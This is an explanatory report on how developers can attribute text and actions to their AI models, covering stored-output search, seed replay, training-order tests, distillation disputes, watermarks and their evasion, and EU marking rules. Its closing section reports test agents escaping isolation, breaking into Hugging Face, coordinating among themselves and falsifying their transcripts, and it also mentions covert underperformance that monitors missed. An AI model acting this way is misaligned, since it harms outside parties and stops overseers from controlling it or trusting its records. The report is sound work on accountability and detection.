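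Searching for a prompt instead of the random draws has the same problem. At temperature 0, the prompt determines the text, apart from rounding differences, so a developer could look for a prompt that makes its model write exactly the suspect text. But "Repeat the following text", followed by the text itself, would make the model write almost any text.

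## What do a developer's records make possible?

A developer that kept its model's outputs can look up a suspect text in them, and one that kept the prompts doesn't have to guess which prompt produced it. Such records give much stronger evidence than a text's style or probability. But they cover only text generated through the developer's own service, and only for as long as the developer keeps them.

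The training record also applies to copies of the model that other people run, but a test based on it needs either an enormous amount of text or expensive retraining. If a developer suspects a rival of training on its model's output, the developer's account records may show who collected that output, but not what the rival did with it.

### Searching stored outputs

A search for exact copies stops working once somebody rewords the text. Krishna and colleagues proposed searching by meaning instead. Software turns each stored output $y_i$ into a list of numbers, $v(y_i)$, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The developer does the same with the suspect text $x$ and finds the closest stored output:

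$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i \frac{v(x)\cdot v(y_i)}{\lVert v(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(y_i)\rVert}$$

An unedited output scores 1, the maximum, and the developer flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

BM25, an older, standard search-engine formula, worked better than the search by meaning. It compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight. In one test, the store held 9,000 answers by three models to the same questions. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 found 95.2% of GPT-2's answers after the heaviest paraphrasing, while the search by meaning found 75.4%. This may be because names, figures and technical terms often survive a paraphrase. For GPT-3.5's answers, BM25 found 96.0%, about two and a half times the share that OpenAI's classifier caught.

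The main test used two much larger stores, filled with passages by a language model that had trained on books or on Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 stored passages and searched for them with BM25, again at a 1% false positive rate:

| Kind of passage | Found among 1 million outputs | Found among 15 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

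As a developer stores more outputs, a human text is more likely to resemble one of them by chance. The developer then has to raise the similarity threshold for a match, and so misses more paraphrases.

A popular service would have a far larger store. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If each fifteenfold increase in the store lowered detection by as much as in the table, a search of one month's outputs would find about 95% of the paraphrased book passages and 63% of the Wikipedia ones. Only a large provider could check this, because buying a billion outputs to build a test store would have cost about $1 million. Someone who knows roughly when a text was written can search fewer outputs. A teacher, for example, could search only the weeks when students were working on an assignment.

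Storage and computing time are not serious obstacles. By the same estimate, ChatGPT's output took up about 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk, and a laptop could search it in about two minutes.

Short texts are harder to find. In a store of 2 million outputs, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and its performance improved with length until about 50 tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the search handled one round of paraphrasing well, but its accuracy fell to about 50% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that nobody knows whether those texts kept their original meaning. If they didn't, the search was arguably right to miss them.

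### What a match proves

A match in the developer's records shows that the model output a text, but not that the model composed it. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in their own essay gets nearly the same essay back, and the developer stores it as output. The stored prompt would show this, so an investigator should read it before accusing anybody.

The same weakness allows deliberate fraud. Sadasivan and colleagues report that they could easily make the search flag human writing. Someone could do this by asking the model to repeat another person's text, which would put a copy in the store. The copy's date would expose the trick if the text had already appeared elsewhere, but not if the victim hadn't published it yet.

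Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well as the developer's records, and discounting any text that appears in both, to avoid flagging famous texts that the model has memorised. No similar check helps with a single translated sentence, because a person and a model may well choose the same words.

Finding no match is weaker evidence. The text might come from another company's model, from an open-weight model on somebody's own computer, or from a conversation the developer has deleted. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider could use its store in court to show that its model did not write a harmful text. To be convincing, the provider would also have to show that the store was complete.

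### Deletion and privacy

In 2023, according to Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to monitor abuse, even if the user had opted out of saving them. A developer with this rule can search the last month's output without storing anything extra. To find an essay from last term, it would have to keep everyone's conversations for longer.

Puccetti warns that storing all output would prevent users from having their data erased, which is their right under European law. He considers this harder to solve than the technical problem of letting outsiders search a company's database. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily, because the law makes exceptions for purposes such as legal claims. That seems a weak basis for keeping millions of people's conversations in case one matters later.

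A public search service would also leak information, even if it answered only yes or no. An employer who found an anonymous complaint could check whether its author had used a chatbot, then search for altered versions of it to guess at details. Krishna and colleagues propose admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting how often they can search. The limit would also hinder people who keep editing a text until the search no longer finds it.

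Puccetti compares five approaches, including watermarks, and rates stored outputs the most resilient to editing, but he recommends them only as a possible supplement. He sees more promise in schools, where students could use a self-contained system whose logs their tutors can read. He also describes a central service that would cover several companies by passing a suspect text to each participating provider.

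### Replaying a known conversation

Suppose someone presents a whole transcript and claims that a model wrote the replies. The developer can check this almost exactly if it knows the prompt, the settings and the random numbers used to generate each reply.

A computer's random numbers usually come from a seed, a starting value that fixes all the numbers that follow. One way to draw a token is to divide the score $z_v$ of every token $v$ by the temperature $T$, add random noise $g_v$, and take the token with the highest total. If the noise is Gumbel noise, each token is drawn with exactly the probability the model gives it at that temperature.

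The method in *DiFR* (2025) uses the seed to recreate the noise. The checker runs the model on the transcript and measures, at each position, how far the token in the transcript falls short of the one the model would have drawn. In essence, the score is

$$\delta_i = \max_v\left(\frac{z_v}{T} + g_v\right) - \left(\frac{z_{x_i}}{T} + g_{x_i}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the token in the transcript. Suppose "Queens" has a score of 2.0 after division by the temperature, and "New" has 1.0. The noise adds −0.3 to the first and 1.1 to the second, so "New" wins with 2.1 against 1.7. If the transcript has "New", $\delta$ is 0. If it has "Queens", $\delta$ is 0.4. A word with a total of −5.8 would give 7.9.

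Rounding differences between computers can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first, but they rarely produce a large gap between the scores. Because the checker follows the transcript token by token, one mismatch doesn't disrupt the later comparisons, as it would if the model wrote the whole reply again.

A known seed gives far stronger evidence than the text's probability alone. If somebody wrote a text without the seed, the chance that it matches a replay with that seed at every position equals the probability that the model would write that text, which is tiny for most long texts. A match is weak evidence for predictable text such as a list of prime numbers, which would match under any seed.

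A provider can also use the model's activations to check. With *TOPLOC* (2025), it computes a compact code from them as the model writes. A checker later runs the model on the same prompt and reply and compares the results. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The code takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space the activations would need. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT was producing a trillion tokens each month. The codes for that many tokens would take about 8 terabytes, somewhat more than the text.

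These methods are meant for customers who want to check whether a provider is running the model it promised. A developer could also use them to confirm that a reply in a disputed transcript is genuine. This might work even after the developer had deleted the conversation, if it had kept the seed or the code and the other party supplied the full text.

These checks rarely help with a text found online, because the finder seldom has the prompt, which may include the operator's hidden instructions, earlier messages and uploaded documents. *TOPLOC* is so sensitive that a genuine reply would fail its check if the developer reconstructed the prompt incorrectly. Editing the text can also cause a failure, because one inserted word shifts all the later tokens, so that each lines up with the wrong noise. A developer that has kept both the prompt and the seed has usually kept the output as well, and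 can search for the text there instead.

### The order of the training data

None of these records covers a copy of an open-weight model that somebody else runs. For that case, Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test, which relies on models remembering their latest training data best. They compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment that still bears traces of earlier writing beneath the latest text. If the developer can put questions to the suspect model, the test works as follows:

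1. Before training, the developer shuffles the examples at random and records their order.
2. Later, it measures how probable the suspect model finds a sample of those examples.
3. It subtracts the log-probabilities from an unrelated model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. It checks whether the examples from late in training tend to get higher values than the early ones.

A model with no connection to that training run should show no such trend, even if it learned from the same documents, because only the shuffle determined their order. The developer can therefore compare the real order with random reshuffles to calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. If the real order fits better than all of 999 reshuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

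The trend is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ examples, the strength of the evidence is

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a $t$ of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is almost no evidence. A million examples give a $t$ of 10 and a p-value of about 10<sup>−23</sup>.

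Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models made from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, by fine-tuning or by averaging the weights of several versions. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for all but six. In the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results, the modifications had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works, with more effort, on a service that returns only text and not probabilities.

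The test also exposed an apparent mistake in a published training record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on data with the duplicates removed, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>, that it was trained on the version that still contained them.

### Testing the text alone

A developer's task is harder when it has only some text and can't query the model that produced it. Of two methods for this case, the one that needs less computation goes through the training batches in order and counts how many eight-token sequences each shares with the text. If the text came from the developer's model, matches should be more common in later batches.

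This takes a huge amount of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but their own results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters suggest it can be higher:

| Tokens of suspect text | Median p-value |
|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,280,000 | 0.025 |
| 6,400,000 | 0.002 |
| 19,200,000 | 0.0003 |

Even 1.28 million tokens is about as long as ten novels. After the model had trained for a further 10% of its original run, 19.2 million tokens gave only weak evidence, with a median p-value of 0.044. The method therefore needs too much text to work on a single social media account, though Kuditipudi and colleagues think it could help estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from one model.

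The other method needs far less text but repeats part of the training. The developer takes a saved copy of the model from shortly before the end of training. It then repeats the last stretch several times, with the examples in a new random order each time. If the suspect text is more probable under the real model than under these near-twins, the text probably came from the real one. The score is

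$$z = \frac{\log p_0(x) - m}{s}$$

where $p_0$ is the real model's probability, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the twins' log-probabilities.

With tiny models that wrote children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. For a more realistic test, Kuditipudi and colleagues used published versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the order of roughly the last 1% of their training data. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Results varied widely, partly because there were only two other versions to compare with. In a quarter of the trials, the p-value was above 0.14 for the smaller model and above 0.06 for the larger.

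Those few hundred tokens were enough to distinguish a model from versions with the same design and data, which is very difficult to do with classifiers or simple probability scores. A missing prompt might also do less harm here than elsewhere, since the real model and the other versions would all lack it. But the test texts were plain continuations of a few opening words, not a chat model's replies to hidden instructions.

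Fine-tuning weakens this method too. In the experiment with tiny models, it stopped working once the user had fine-tuned the model on an amount of data equal to 1% of its original training data. Repeating even 1% of a leading model's training several times would be very expensive, so a developer might do it for a lawsuit but probably not to check a suspicious web page. Searching widely would also risk false accusations. If a developer tested 10,000 unconnected accounts and acted on any p-value below 0.001, it would wrongly accuse about ten of them.

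### Who collected the output?

A rival can distil a model by training on its output, without copying its weights. Any trace of the original's training order would probably be much fainter in the rival's model, and Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test their method on such models. Developers that suspect distillation have relied mainly on account records.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers.

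| Company | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure; the timing fitted its product plans |

The pattern across accounts mattered more than any single prompt. One request to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model but an odd request for a customer to make repeatedly.

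Linking such accounts to a company is less certain than showing that they worked together. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. But its statement describes the evidence without including the logs, so outsiders can't check it.

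Even a developer with perfect logs could show only that a company obtained its model's output. Anthropic came closest to linking output with training in the case of MiniMax, whose campaign it noticed before the company released the model in question. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The shift strongly suggests that somebody was deliberately collecting the best available answers, but it doesn't show how many of them MiniMax used in training or how much they improved its model.

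### The replies

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits, and that many commentators were unsympathetic because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over downloaded books. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to whether the accounts existed.

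In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance, but he too did not address the evidence about the accounts.

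A more specific dispute followed in July, when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). China insisted that its AI sector had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected that the US officials had shown no evidence.

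A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, which left 15 days to train a new model. This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but a weaker one against distillation in general, because fine-tuning at the end of training takes much less time and can be enough to pass on a style. Moonshot could also have used answers from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

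In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed that one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos class of models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, put the number of accused laboratories at seven and Alibaba's exchanges at 151 million.

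### Evidence from the rival's model

Anyone can look for signs of distillation in a rival model's writing, but a resemblance such as Kimi K3's to Claude has several possible explanations besides fake accounts. A company might collect Claude's writing from the public web, where there is plenty of it, or buy other people's transcripts. ClawBeat lists purchased transcripts among the methods Anthropic described.

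Similar behaviour is also poor evidence that one model was derived from another's weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported Anthropic's September claim that Chinese laboratories had diverted their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. If so, a text from the rival's service would sound like Claude because Claude wrote it. A classifier can't distinguish this from imitation, but Anthropic could test for it by sending the rival's service a question that nobody else would ask and checking whether it turned up in Anthropic's own logs.

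If the claim is true, it also adds to the privacy problem. The diverted prompts reportedly exposed sensitive military and government data, so Anthropic's logs would contain information from people who never chose to use Claude.

Account records can show that a rival had access to a developer's model output, and the rival's model may write like the developer's, but neither fact proves that the access caused the resemblance. A developer could connect the two by watermarking its model's answers, since a model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. Puccetti cites experiments in which marking 5% of the training data was enough for a statistically significant result, and later work that needed only 1%. A developer could mark only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, then look for the watermark in the rival's next model. The rival might still remove the watermark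 by fine-tuning its model on other text.

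## How much more reliable is a watermark?

A watermark lets a developer decide in advance how often its detector will wrongly flag human writing or rivals' output. This makes a positive result stronger evidence than one from a classifier, especially for attribution. But a watermark isn't clearly better at detecting the text a model did write. OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages at a 1% false positive rate, which some methods for unmarked text can match, and editing quickly weakens the watermark.

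### Counting favoured words

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each a probability of one half. Software normally picks between them with a random number. To add a watermark, it uses a secret key instead.

In a simple watermark, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to label every token in the vocabulary as favoured or not, as if by tossing a coin for each. It then draws two candidates for the next token according to the model's probabilities. If only one is favoured, it writes that one. Otherwise it picks between them at random.

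Half the time, both draws produce the same word, which has a 1/2 chance of being favoured. The rest of the time, they produce different words, and there is a 3/4 chance that at least one is favoured. Overall, 62.5% of words chosen this way are favoured, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The labels change with the preceding tokens, so the model still writes "overcast" and "grey" equally often in the long run.

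If the model gives each token $v$ a probability of $p_v$, the share of favoured tokens is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\Big(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\Big)$$

When the model is certain of the next token, the sum is 1 and the share is 50%, so that token carries no mark.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the labels and counts the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text it finds 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 117 or more only 1% of the time. Marked text of the same length averages 125 and reaches 117 about 89% of the time. The table shows how this simple watermark performs at other lengths and with a stricter threshold. The last column is for text in which the model has no choice about half the tokens.

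| Tokens | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at one false positive in a million | Caught at 1%, half the tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 200 | 89% | 11% | 28% |
| 400 | 99.7% | 60% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 94% |

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted for Claude, uses the same principle but runs many such rounds for each token, so the detector has more to count.

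### Why knowing the model isn't enough

The mark records how the software made its random choices, which a copy of the model can't reveal. A developer that didn't use a key when its model wrote a text can't add one afterwards, however much it knows about the model. The detector needs only the key. *WaterMax* (2024) describes a watermarking method that also allows detection without the original model, with some guarantee on the false positive rate.

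A watermark avoids two problems with probability scores. The detector doesn't need the prompt, because each token's label depends only on the few tokens before it, which are in the text. The writer's style doesn't matter either. Someone writing formulaic English as a second language has the same 50% chance of using a favoured token as anyone else, and so does a rival's model that imitates Claude, provided it hasn't learned the watermark from Claude's output. The detector must count a repeated phrase only once, or a repetitive text could look watermarked by accident.

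Pushing the model harder towards favoured tokens would make the watermark easier to find but would also distort the writing. *WaterMax* notes that leaving the model's probabilities intact protects quality but limits how detectable the watermark can be. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

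### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI. OpenAI built prototypes but did not release them. Willison (2024), commenting on a Wall Street Journal report, noted that they had existed for about two years. In April 2023, a survey that OpenAI commissioned found that people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one.

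After the Journal's report, OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed and explained its hesitation (The Decoder, 2024). The detector worked well on paraphrased text, but OpenAI called the watermark "trivial" to get round in other ways. A user could translate the text, have another model rewrite it, or have the original model insert a special character between words and then delete those characters. The last method works because the software chose each word using labels that depended on the special characters, so the detector calculates different labels once they are deleted.

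OpenAI also worried about people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Even a correct detection could harm them if readers took any watermark as a sign of cheating. Although the false positive rate was low, checking large volumes of text would still flag some human writing by mistake.

These are better reasons for not giving teachers a detector than for not marking text at all. The mark would still help identify text that people copy without trying to hide its source. A company that marks its text when its rivals don't also risks losing users to them, but a law binding every provider would largely remove that risk.

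### Article 50(2) and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act introduced such a duty. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply.

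Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The code calls for two layers of marking in most media: digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is required for free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

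Under the code, a company may log its output as a supplement, but logs alone don't satisfy the requirements. It may also add a detector for unmarked text. The code calls this forensic detection and describes it as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

Watermarks don't fully meet those standards either. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no existing watermark satisfied all four criteria, and Puccetti reached the same conclusion about every kind of marking. The code therefore lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until more reliable detectors exist. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance by adding a public signpost to the content to show which company's detector to use.

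### Claude's mark and textGrain

Information Age reported that by August 2026 Google was using SynthID to mark most of the text its AI generated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since followed, in different ways.

Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text that customers get through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models back to Claude Opus 3 as supported. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Detection is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, the media and educational bodies, and for selected businesses that must check their own output. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations of the marking gives a detection rate.

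Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. Raschka wondered why Anthropic couldn't mark only EU users' text, since the software adds the mark as the model writes. A reader replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up. That is a good argument for marking everything, but OpenAI's choice shows that marking by region is at least possible.

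OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI would add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Customers using OpenAI's programming interface can switch it on anywhere for selected models, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

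OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but it gave no figures for that comparison. In the results it published for textGrain alone, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, as expected, because mathematical text leaves less choice of words. The code's threshold for marking is 200 tokens, so even under good conditions OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of the shortest texts the code covers.

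The public can't yet use either company's text detector. Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### Is a marked text easier to catch?

On catch rate alone, textGrain doesn't stand out. The figures below are for a 1% false positive rate, but the tests used different texts and models, so small differences mean little.

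| Method | Texts it should catch | Caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | Psychology passages, 200 tokens | about 80% | Rijo |
| textGrain | Psychology passages, 400 tokens | about 95% | Rijo |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | GPT-3.5's long answers | 40.5% | Krishna and colleagues |
| Uncertainty++ with the source model | News articles, mostly by base models | 83.5% | Guo and colleagues |
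| Log-perplexity test with the source model | Continuations by three open models | 72% to 100% | Radvand and Duenyas |
| Classifier trained on the version it checks | Rewritten research abstracts | 99.9% (median) | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Search of 15 million stored outputs | Paraphrased book passages | 97.3% | Krishna and colleagues |

The log-perplexity test and Uncertainty++ had an easier task than a developer usually has, because the models were continuing the opening of a human-written text. The classifiers had been trained on the same kind of text they were tested on.

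The false positive rates also apply to different texts. The 1% rate for the probability scores and trained classifiers holds only for the human texts in a particular collection, not for other human writing or the output of a rival's model. A watermark detector should keep roughly the same rate on any text written without the watermark key.

Suppose the college from the earlier example receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by ChatGPT, and that these 200 are all watermarked and as easy to detect as the 400-token psychology passages. The detector would flag 190 of the ChatGPT essays and about 8 of the students' own, so 96% of its flags would be right, compared with 42% for OpenAI's 2023 classifier. The college would still miss anyone who used a model without a watermark.

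### Why a few edits do so much damage

Editing is where textGrain does badly. According to Rijo, detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

If each label in the simple watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, changing one token spoils the evidence from that token and the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random places, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the tokens still carry the mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would then catch about 7% of 200-token texts, down from 89%. It would still catch about 63% if the changed tokens formed one continuous block. With scattered changes, it would catch more of the longer texts, about 31% at 1,000 tokens.

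Making a watermark depend on fewer preceding tokens would help it survive editing. But the labels would then repeat more often, so an outsider with many samples could more easily learn which words the key favours and forge the mark.

### What a mark does not prove

A watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but the ideas may be someone else's. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude carries a watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. The watermark also doesn't identify the user who asked for the text.

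Proofreading is a harder case. Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark flags text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replied the next day that light corrections may leave too few of Claude's own words for the mark to register. Both can be right, because whether the mark registers depends on the length of the text and how much Claude changed. Puccetti observes that the Act doesn't define the assistive use it exempts, so it doesn't help to decide which edits are exempt.

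Someone could also use a mark to mislead readers deliberately. They could have a model write a long, harmless article about a medicine, then change "safe" to "unsafe" in two places, and the text would still carry the company's mark. Puccetti considers this a general dilemma, because a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing, while one that nobody can forge, such as a digital signature, is easy to remove. If anyone could use the detector, removing a mark would also be easier, because people could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found it.

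### What a missing mark does not prove

A developer's detector may find no watermark because the text is too short or too heavily edited, or because an older model wrote it before the developer began marking output. ChatGPT's text from outside the EU normally has no watermark, and users of an open-weight model can delete the code that adds one. The detector would also miss another company's watermark, because that company uses a different key.

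Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT wrote a 200-token passage, then finds no watermark in it. If ChatGPT would have marked the passage, and the mark would be as easy to detect as in OpenAI's psychology texts, with no editing, the chance falls to about 17%. If somebody has changed a quarter of the words, reducing the detection rate to 17%, the chance falls only to about 46%. If the user was outside the EU with marking switched off, it stays at 50%.

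## Can a developer establish what its model did?

A watermark can show that a model probably wrote a text, but not that a model ran a command, opened an account or deleted a file. To establish what its model did, a developer has to notice that something happened, link the event to a particular model and run, and work out why the model acted as it did.

OpenAI and Anthropic took between a week and seven months to discover what had happened in the incidents they disclosed in 2025 and 2026, and outsiders sometimes noticed first. Once the companies had opened the right logs, they linked the incidents to a model fairly quickly, and neither reported using the model's style or token probabilities to do it. The reasons for the models' behaviour remain partly unclear, and the models' own explanations have been unreliable.

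### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The tests used agents, which are running copies of a model that can carry out commands without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They first ran a command on its servers on 11 July, and the intrusion ended on 13 July.

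Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says that an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the activity. The company then used an open-weight model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both guesses were wrong.

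OpenAI, by contrast, had the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had attacked anybody. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the event.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July, partly by luck. The day before, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. That activity was not part of the break-in, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken two of those credentials and that the company had already replaced them. Hugging Face had also found the same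 storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two attackers can steal the same password. OpenAI says this match showed only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and storage account made the link much stronger, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone.

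### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline on 5 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

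OpenAI therefore knew before the break-in that its agents were misbehaving. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating in an organised way, or why that mattered. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the system had to find, though, and a monitor usually does better on a past incident than on a new kind of misbehaviour. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed cases in which a model did poor work without saying so.

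### Which copies took part?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

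About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running with some safeguards turned off. A message's style can't reliably show which of hundreds of copies wrote it, so the researchers matched messages to about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

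To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of what those agents had done there. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time.

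Some of the agents had also tampered with the records. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that the agent had falsified. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers.

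A developer can trust its log only to the extent that the agent could not alter it. Hugging Face's records were valuable partly because a different company kept them. To hide an attack completely, an agent would have had to alter both companies' records.

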